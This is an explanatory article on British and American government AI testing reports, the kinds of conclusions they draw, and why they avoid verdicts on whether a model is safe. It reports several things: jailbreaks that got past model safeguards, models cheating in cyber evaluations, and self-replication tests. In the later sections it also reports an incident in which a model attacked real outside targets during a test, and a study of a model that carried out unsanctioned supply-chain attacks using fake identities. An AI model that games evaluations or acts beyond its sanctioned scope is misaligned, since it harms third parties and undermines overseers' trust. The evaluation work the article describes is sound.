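# Why government AI test reports rarely say whether a model is safe

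## How governments test AI models and what a report could conclude

Governments test advanced AI models for abilities that might hurt people, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States each have a public body that does this testing, and since 2024 both have published reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The reports contain many scores and comparisons, but they almost never say that a model is safe, that it is too dangerous, or that its developer should hold it back.

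### The two institutes

The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. The government made the team permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. (UK AISI is short for both names.) The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department. Responsibility for the institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, which announced the change in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

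*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives two reasons for putting such a team inside government. Most testing of the strongest models in 2023 took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not check the results, and some tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper also says that the institute "is not a regulator", that its tests would not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that the institute would take no responsibility for release decisions.

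The Biden administration announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It started small, with about $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science", and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems.

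The center got its third name in 2026. President Trump ordered federal departments in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their writing, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and by October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The reports it published up to that summer carry the older names. The White House has also become more involved in the center's work. Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it in about April 2026, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Staff have since begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

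### One test, from access to publication

A pre-deployment test, which is done before a developer releases a model, depends on the developer's consent. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The American institute also relied on consent, signing memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models and a chance to suggest improvements before release, according to The Verge's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Such an access agreement sets the terms on which the institute may test, including what it may publish.

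Favours can stop. In September 2026 the White House asked the developers to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before the British got their access back. (A model already open to the public is another matter. The institute can test it without asking, and regularly does.)

Once testers have access to a model, they can start with the cheapest method, which is to send it hundreds of questions and have software mark the answers. This gives a quick reading of the model's abilities. *Our First Year*, an account of UK AISI's work up to November 2024 by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, describes two slower methods. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through a realistic scenario with the model. In a human uplift study, the institute recruits ordinary users, such as novices, and measures whether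 they get further with a potentially harmful task when they use the AI than when they don't. For threats to national security, the American institute can also call on a taskforce that includes experts from the departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Agent tasks are closer to real work. The model gets a goal and a set of software tools, then works alone through many steps. Cyberattack tasks take place in a cyber range, a simulated network of vulnerable machines that experts build so that each break-in opens the way to the next. The AI Security Institute cautioned in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

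How well a model does on such a task also depends on the testers, who write the prompts, build the tools and decide how much computing the model may use. This effort to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. A 2026 entry in the AI Security Institute's index of its posts reports that raising the limit on computing changed the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be moving.

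The tests described so far measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The version the public uses has safeguards. It is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and filters catch some of what gets past that training. Testers therefore also attack the safeguards, looking for a wording or trick (a "jailbreak") that gets the harmful help anyway. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI combined question-and-task benchmarks, cyber ranges and an assessment of the safeguards in one exercise when it tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026.

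The developer then receives the findings privately, ideally while there is still time to fix a filter or delay a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so private reporting is useful regardless of what the public learns.

A government can publish all of its test results, some of them or none. Britain's institute usually publishes some. Ilott and Leung explained that it cannot release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". The American body has moved towards publishing none. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told the body to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still came out in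 July. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the American body as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

### Five kinds of statement

Suppose an institute does decide to publish. It has tested Model M on a cyber range, a simulated company network that takes 20 steps to capture. Model M captured the network in six of ten attempts. The statements below run from weakest to strongest. The model, the range, and all the figures and grades are invented.

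| Kind of statement | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Score | Model M captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. |
| Comparison | The best earlier model did so in 2 of 10, and a skilled person needs about 15 hours. |
| Capability threshold crossed | Model M can capture a small company's network unaided, the level at which stronger protections become necessary. |
| Risk rating | Model M's cyber abilities rate "severe", the third of four grades. |
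| Judgement on release | The developer should not release Model M until its filters block such attacks. |

The score requires the least trust from the reader, who must still assume that Model M captured the network rather than finding a way around the exercise. That is a real concern, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Ten attempts is also a small sample. Six successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

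A comparison also assumes that both models were tested under the same conditions. If Model M had ten times the computing budget of the earlier model, the difference in budget may explain the gap between six and two. Luck could also explain it. If the two models were equally good and eight of their twenty attempts succeeded, Model M would get six or more of those eight successes by chance about one time in twelve.

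Comparing models with people also requires deciding which people to use. UK AISI's "time horizon" measure rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that the model can finish alone. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate does not establish how long the tasks must be before a model's abilities are cause for concern.

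Somebody has to settle that, and justify applying results from the simulated range to real networks, before an institute can report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Model M beat a simulated network that nobody was guarding, whereas the invented threshold concerns a real company, which may have an administrator who would notice the attack. Successes are also stronger evidence than failures. Six captures are good evidence that Model M can do this, at least on that range, but ten failures could mean either that it can't or that the testers didn't draw out its full ability.

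Britain has no agreed thresholds to apply. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the institute was working with industry, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds". In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of definitions for "acceptable harms and risk thresholds" as the first of ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

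To rate the risk from Model M's abilities as "severe" rather than "moderate", the institute has to judge how they would lead to harm. That means estimating who would use them, what those people could already do without the model, whom they would target, and how much damage would follow. A gang that already employs good hackers may gain little from Model M, while ten thousand amateurs might gain a lot. Two testers who agree on every score can still disagree about the rating because they make different assumptions about who the attackers would be.

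A judgement on whether to release a model depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine. It must account for safeguards, since a dangerous ability may be tolerable if a filter reliably blocks it. It arguably must also account for benefits, which for a model like this one include helping defenders find their own weak spots before attackers do. The committee argued that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. For now, companies largely make those decisions. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. The committee lists the lack of any power to halt a release as one of the ten gaps it identified.

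### How a developer rates its own model

Developers do make the stronger statements about their own products. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous abilities on a scale that includes "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were graded High. A Critical grade requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

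On a scale like this, the company considers harm when it writes the definitions, and a model gets a grade by crossing a threshold. Whoever applies the scale mostly has to decide what the model is able to do. That still takes judgment, such as deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

*Path to Astra* contains all five kinds of statement within a few pages. OpenAI reported that its Astra model got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that it met the Critical threshold, graded it accordingly, and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI also wrote the scale, ran the tests, and had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

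Most of what UK AISI's index records about named models, from early 2024 to October 2026, is a score or a comparison: a model is among the strongest tested, or the second to finish a simulated attack, or some months behind the leaders. The institutes rarely conclude whether a model is safe, although a public tester with nothing to sell would seem better placed to do so than a company selling the model.

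## What the published reports said and left unsaid

### Five models without names

UK AISI published its first detailed test results in May 2024. They covered five large language models that the public could already use, which the institute had tested the month before, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute identified the models only by colour, as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

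In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, UK AISI (2024) started with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to get past security obstacles to reach hidden text. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles for high-school students. Apart from some reverse engineering, they made no progress on 12 puzzles for university students. Answers to public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, so the institute also wrote ten of its own. The models did about as well on those, which suggests they weren't just remembering answers.

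The models did much better in chemistry and biology. Experts wrote more than 600 questions for the institute, and people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered some of them. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as these people. The models were weak as agents. Purple and Blue finished 20–40% of the software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and none of those that can take more than four hours.

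The institute also attacked the safeguards of four of the five models. Green complied with as many as 28% of the institute's own harmful questions when asked directly. With a basic jailbreak, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. The jailbreaks didn't make the models much less accurate on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. UK AISI concluded that all the models it tested were "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks.

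UK AISI wrote that its work did not provide "any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". The models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and almost anyone could talk them into sharing it. But whether they are unsafe also depends on whether that knowledge lets people do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. Human experts had reached similar scores with a search engine and an hour's work, and making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. UK AISI was running human uplift studies but had no results to report yet.

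Missing evidence does not explain why the institute left out the models' names. A school that had bought access to one of the five models could not find out whether it was the one called Green, but the developers could, because the institute gave each of them detailed findings about its own model.

### Two joint reports and a disclaimer

The British and American institutes did name the model in their joint test report of November 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested it and given Anthropic their first findings before its release on 22 October, but the public had been using the model for four weeks when the report came out.

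Each institute ran its own hacking tests and compared Sonnet with older models. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in US AISI's tests, Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, one challenge fewer than the best older model, which solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges that it chose itself. At the level it calls "cybersecurity apprentice", Sonnet solved 36% and the best older model solved 29%.

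Sonnet had a clearer lead at improving machine-learning programs, where US AISI scored it at 57% of the best human improvement and the runner-up at 48%. In biology, US AISI found Sonnet well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions, but ahead of them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. (UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.)

The strongest conclusion was that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. Public jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and UK AISI found that the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". The institutes added that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and that these results alone were not enough to determine the model's risks.

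On the first page of the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the results as showing whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They explained that they had tested only a few subjects, their methods were still changing, their findings were preliminary, and a risk assessment would need other evidence that they had not collected. The shorter web summary, which most people are more likely to read, leaves out the warning about release, but it describes the findings as preliminary and mentions the limited time and resources.

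The institutes also warned that their comparisons could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities". They had tuned their agent software to work well with the two versions of Sonnet, and they had not adjusted for what each model cost to run. They tuned the software so that they wouldn't miss any dangerous jump in the new model's ability, and they accepted that Sonnet might look somewhat better than it was.

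This makes the American hacking result more reassuring than the disclaimer suggests. Even with the tuning in its favour, Sonnet solved no more challenges than a model that anyone could already use. That could support a case for release, since a new model adds little danger when it can do little that older ones can't, even if its safeguards are weak. The institutes had gathered much of the evidence for this argument, and had chosen older public models partly to help readers think about real-world effects, but they did not make it. They also cautioned, with good reason, that users would have much longer with Sonnet than the testers had, and would probably find ways to get more out of it.

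The December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 repeats the disclaimer almost word for word. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said their results did not show whether a system was "safe or appropriate for release" and warned against relying on the comparisons. The model solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model solved 35%. o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

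The two published versions of the findings differ on UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges. The web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1 36% and the best older model 46%, whereas the technical report gives both 46%. The institutes concluded overall that o1 performed largely "on par" with the older models, apart from its extra ability in cryptography.

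The institutes did not report on o1's safeguards. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to build workarounds, and the public version might therefore have been more capable. The institutes wrote that they made no claims about how other versions would perform.

The two governments' institutes published their report on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. On release day, OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), said that both institutes had tested o1 but that the results were "not included in this report".

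### Two years of tests, pooled

UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled the results and reported large gains in almost every area. The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. During 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

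By then UK AISI also had some of the evidence on uplift that it had lacked in May 2024. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for instance, slightly more than half of the other group would have. A person with workable instructions still has to carry them out, but the institute reported that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks too.

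The report names no models. UK AISI wrote that it wanted to show trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". This omission matters most in the results on safeguards. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested, but some systems were far harder to break than others. An expert needed ten minutes to get a leading system to help with biological misuse, using a trick that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new trick. UK AISI attributed such differences mostly to how much effort the companies had made, but did not state which company had made more.

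The report contains no capability thresholds of the institute's own either. UK AISI mentioned that it assesses models against the developers' thresholds, but it published no results from those assessments. So a lack of assessments can't explain why the report never states that a model crossed a threshold.

UK AISI did judge how likely one danger was in the real world. It tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission, using 11 tasks that represent parts of that process. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute nonetheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because they were still poor at the later steps and would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. This is reassuring, but it applies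 to current models as a group and doesn't establish whether any particular company's model is safe.

### Bolder statements about hacking

In April 2026 UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on a single named model from Anthropic. AISI put the model's success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks at 73%. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

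The institute also put Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, where a full attack on a simulated company has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The institute cautioned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment.

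UK AISI concluded from the successes that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once it had a way in. The phrase "at least" sets only a minimum. The range was undefended, so the institute could not be sure how the model would do against good defences. The 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1 contain no statement this direct about what a model could do to a real target.

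This is close to the invented statement that Model M had crossed a capability threshold, but UK AISI described only the ability, not what the developer would have to do about it.

The post ends by advising organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs. It gives no advice to Anthropic, which at the time was letting only a small group use the model. The institute didn't address whether that restriction was necessary, excessive or too weak, which was an obvious question for anyone reading the results.

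A few weeks later UK AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could already use through ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to The Decoder's news report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference is within the margin of error. The Mythos Preview score is a few points lower than the one UK AISI had published in April. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

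The findings on GPT-5.5's safeguards bear more directly on its release. In six hours, UK AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. At least in The Decoder's account, UK AISI drew no conclusion about whether OpenAI should have delayed the release.

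The Decoder suggested that Anthropic "could have skipped that extra layer of caution" with Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking and was already public. But the scores show only that the two models are similar, so one could as easily conclude that OpenAI should have been more careful.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results for both models. A newer version of Mythos Preview, supplied by Anthropic, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had now completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour by chance nearly one time in five. Its completion of Cooling Tower is better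 evidence, because no model had done that before.

The newer version was still called "Mythos Preview". UK AISI said such updates can change its estimates of what the best models can do, even when no new model comes out. A judgement that "Mythos Preview" was fit for release would therefore have needed to specify a version, and perhaps an expiry date.

In the same post, the institute wrote that its evidence could not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold", or how models would perform against well-defended systems. Part of the difficulty with the first is that a forecast needs a threshold, and none had been set. If the threshold were hacking tasks that take an expert 48 hours, and the best model could now reliably do 12-hour ones, reaching it would take two doublings, or a little more than nine months at the rate that UK AISI estimated in February.

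The second number was also becoming hard to get. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the institute's longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, even with a tight limit on computing. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. From these scores, the institute could tell that the models had reached the top of its scale, but not how far above it they were.

### What a model does without permission

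In its September 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI wanted to know whether a model would attack someone it had not been told to attack. The hacking tests, by contrast, measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack.

On 28 July, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking test. The agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. An October entry in UK AISI's index of posts names Mythos 5 as the model that pursued the attack, which it describes as an attempted supply-chain attack. In such an attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses, so that the target unknowingly installs it.

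*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this safely in a simulated environment with no real network. Whenever the model ran a command or wrote to somebody, another AI model made up the response. The scenarios gave the model a hard hacking exercise, a permitted target and, in most cases, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times.

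GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra created fake identities and made harmless contributions first to win the trust of the project's maintainers. These rates may be too low, since many runs ended while the model was still trying to get past a simulated sign-up page.

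The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved in early testing. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. When the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. In 82% of the runs in these scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific. It always got the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

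Astra may have detected that the situations weren't real, in which case its attacks would show little about how it behaves when people could get hurt. Souly and colleagues accepted that this may explain some of the behaviour, but they still called it "concerning" and concluded that Astra "may attempt to perform actions that result in real-world harm". This warning about a named model is much blunter than anything in the 2024 reports.

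Yet the report doesn't assess whether OpenAI's defences were good enough, which is what someone deciding on a release would most want to know. The researchers switched off the filters that OpenAI built to block such attacks, because they wanted to see what the model would try without them. They thought the filters would probably have stopped much of this, but they didn't measure how much. They also wrote that defences such as isolation and monitoring were increasingly critical to "enable safe and secure deployment".

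UK AISI did this testing before the model's public release, according to its report *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI had already rated Astra's hacking ability Critical and named two dangers that its safeguards must cover in a model with that much ability: criminals using the model, and unauthorised action by the model itself. AISI produced evidence on the second danger and left it to others to decide what that evidence meant for the release.

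### The reports against the five kinds of statement

The table below compares these reports with the five kinds of statement an institute could make. It leaves out CAISI's reports on Chinese models and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which went further.

| Report | Score | Comparison | Capability threshold crossed | Risk rating | Judgement on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
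| Five models, May 2024 | Yes | With experts and each other, under colour names | No | No | No; disclaims any assurance of "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes, with a warning that it is unreliable | No | No | No; explicit disclaimer |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes, with the same warning | No | No | No; explicit disclaimer |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Yes, for unnamed models | With experts and over time | No; results against developers' thresholds unpublished | No | No |
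| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part: a real-world ability, but no threshold | No | No |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 (as The Decoder relayed it) | Yes | Yes | None relayed | None relayed | None relayed |
| Pace of cyber progress, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No; evidence can't show when one will be reached | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No, but calls the behaviour "concerning" | No |

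## The case that the tests cannot support a verdict

UK AISI gave its scientific reason for withholding verdicts in October 2024, a few weeks before the Sonnet report came out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its blog post on how outsiders should test AI models, called the science "too nascent" for certification, meaning confident assurances that a particular system is safe. The institute still thought the tests worth doing. Without deciding whether a model is safe, a tester can independently check the developer's claims and find weaknesses that the developer can fix.

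Someone who tests an AI model can't be sure the tests have pushed it as hard as they need to, and nobody has settled how much a model must withstand to count as safe. A lift inspector, by contrast, can hang a known weight from the cable and knows how much the cable has to hold.

### Between a score and a verdict

A score measures what the testers got a model to do, and the model may be capable of more. UK AISI wrote that its elicitation had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined person could get from a model. In the Sonnet tests, one of UK AISI's software tools performed badly, and the agent mishandled a setting for the name of the machine it was supposed to attack. US AISI and UK AISI reported that results improved once the testers fixed both problems. If nobody had noticed them, the lower score would have looked like a limit of the model.

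Test results also depend on how much text an agent is allowed to read and write. Testers usually cap this for each task with a budget measured in tokens, which are small chunks of text. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company, with less than 30 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million also let the best models finish longer tasks. The length they could manage four times in five rose from about two hours of a human expert's time to about 14. If a government had set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would have been well under it on the small budget and well over it on the large one.

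Testers can at least measure whether a budget was too small. If a model's score stops rising as its computing budget grows, a larger budget probably won't reveal much more. In the American hacking tests, cutting Sonnet's message limit from 100 to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%, so raising the limit to 200 would probably have added little. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. But a score that levels off with one set of tools might level off higher with better ones, and UK AISI tried only one agent design on Sonnet.

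Testers also can't have a model attempt the real harms they are worried about, such as shutting down a power grid, so the institutes use safer tasks that call on similar skills. US AISI tested Sonnet on practical laboratory biology and left out knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI had listed nine kinds of hacking skill that might matter in a real attack, but its Sonnet tests left out three of them: tricking people into giving access, writing malicious software, and knowing the systems that run critical infrastructure. UK AISI had found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one kind of hacking to another, so weak results on the six skills it tested would not have been much reassurance about the other three.

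The tests that stand in for real attacks have become more realistic since then. The Last Ones combines many skills in one attack, and in December 2026 UK AISI reported results on a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Someone still has to compare such simulations with real attacks to find out how well the simulations predict them.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not show how much harm would follow from it. That also requires estimates of who would misuse the model and with what results, which the institutes call a risk model. Without one, UK AISI wrote, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test shows an AI model raising a novice's chance of breaking into a company from 1% to 3%. That would mean 20 extra break-ins if 1,000 novices try and 2,000 if 100,000 try, but the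 test can't measure how many will try.

UK AISI had started mapping these routes to harm by 2024. It found the work difficult because the same abilities also have good uses, much depends on factors outside the AI system, and the details often involve sensitive information about particular criminals or states. In February 2026, the institutes of nine countries and the European Union had still not agreed whether evaluations should use risk models, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Part of the reason was that some evaluations aren't about risk. But a verdict on safety is about risk, so it needs a risk model.

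The missing risk models also make it harder to set thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a discussion on the subject at the AI Action Summit raised the difficulty of translating between limits on risk and limits on capability. In the invented example, a government willing to tolerate 100 extra break-ins a year could accept a model that raised each novice's chance of success by ten percentage points if 1,000 novices were likely to try, but by only a tenth of a point if 100,000 were.

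### What a few weeks of testing can support

Pre-deployment tests have to fit into the time before a launch. In 2024 UK AISI was trying out three tiers of testing, an approach it described as its ideal and still a work in progress.

The light tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and writing a report. They can cover many subjects and flag a possible jump in ability, but they are not very accurate and give little confidence that the testers have seen the best the model can do. The standard tier takes one to two weeks and adds manual work, in which people tune the prompts and tools to the model, develop new attacks on its safeguards, and look closely at examples of success and failure. UK AISI thought this was enough for "meaningful conclusions" where the light tests had suggested a worrying improvement on earlier models.

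The elevated tier takes several weeks and includes full red-teaming by experts and sometimes a human uplift study. It can support a rigorous assessment of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold up. Even this tier can't establish how many people would misuse the model or how much harm is acceptable, so its results alone would not justify a verdict on safety.

A model gets the slower, more thorough tests only if the quick ones find something concerning or surprising. This saves effort, but a model that does badly on the quick tests because of a bug or a poor prompt may never get the thorough ones. UK AISI listed such false negatives as an open problem.

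US AISI and UK AISI tested Sonnet during a limited period of access. They wrote that longer testing would allow "more robust conclusions", as would greater resources, a wider choice of agent designs, and observation of the released model in realistic use. Extra time would help mainly with elicitation and coverage, but it wouldn't produce a threshold for judging whether the model is safe.

Lack of time also explains less once a model is public. The institutes could keep testing Sonnet after its release, and they said they planned more extensive tests of that kind. An institute could publish a provisional judgement at launch and a firmer one months later. UK AISI had two years of results to draw on for its Trends Report, but that report contained no verdicts on particular models either.

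### What 13 challenges out of 40 can establish

Suppose an institute did want to pass or fail a model on its score. The American hacking result for Sonnet is a pass rate, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Sonnet had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges and solved 13 of them, or 32.5%. Pass rates are also the main statistic in UK AISI's pre-deployment testing, according to its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

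Now invent a pass mark, such that a model which solves 40% or more of these challenges needs stronger protections. Sonnet scored 7.5 points below the mark. The institutes have a standard way of judging whether such a gap means anything. They give each challenge a score of one or zero, take the standard deviation of those scores, and divide it by the square root of the number of challenges:

√(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40 ≈ 0.468 ÷ 6.32 ≈ 0.074

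The standard error is about 7.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, runs from about 18% to 47%. The 40% pass mark is well inside that range, so the test cannot establish with confidence whether Sonnet's true rate was above or below it. A model with a true rate of exactly 40% would solve 13 challenges or fewer about one time in five.

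The "true rate" here is the share of all challenges like these that Sonnet would solve. US AISI and UK AISI noted that their error bars mostly reflect the chance that a different selection of tasks would have given a different score. The 40 challenges matter only as a sample of what the model could do elsewhere. If they mattered in themselves, like the questions on a school exam, an institute could set its threshold on them alone, and Sonnet would have fallen three short. If Sonnet had solved the same share of a little over 150 challenges, the interval would no longer include 40%.

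The comparison with older models is even less reliable. The earlier Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview tied for the best result with 14 challenges, one more than the new Sonnet. Each solved the same 13 as the new Sonnet, plus one that it solved in only one of ten attempts.

Averaging over all 400 attempts reverses the order, with the new Sonnet at 26.5%, o1-preview at 25.8% and the earlier Sonnet at 25.3%. With either statistic, the differences are smaller than the measurement error. A verdict that depended on whether the new Sonnet was better than what the public already had would change with the choice of statistic.

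These are ordinary measurement problems, however, and scientists usually deal with them by publishing an interval around the result. A result that can't separate 32.5% from 40% can still rule out 80%. If a government were concerned about a model that could solve four challenges out of five, a score of 13 out of 40 would be enough to show that Sonnet wasn't one, provided that the testers had drawn out most of what it could do.

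### Why danger is easier to show than safety

One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, and later failures don't change this. Failures are much weaker evidence.

If a model fails a task in all ten of ten independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt will fail all ten with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.26.

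They would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 1%. At 30 million tokens per attempt, the least that any model needed to complete The Last Ones, that is nine billion tokens for a single cyber range. Even a 1% success rate may not be reassuring if failure has no consequences for the attacker, because 100 independent attempts at those odds give a 63% chance of at least one success.

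The calculation also assumes the testers' methods are sound. If UK AISI had run The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens, every model would have failed, however often the institute repeated the test. The statistical limit would have dropped towards zero, even though some of those models could complete the attack with more tokens.

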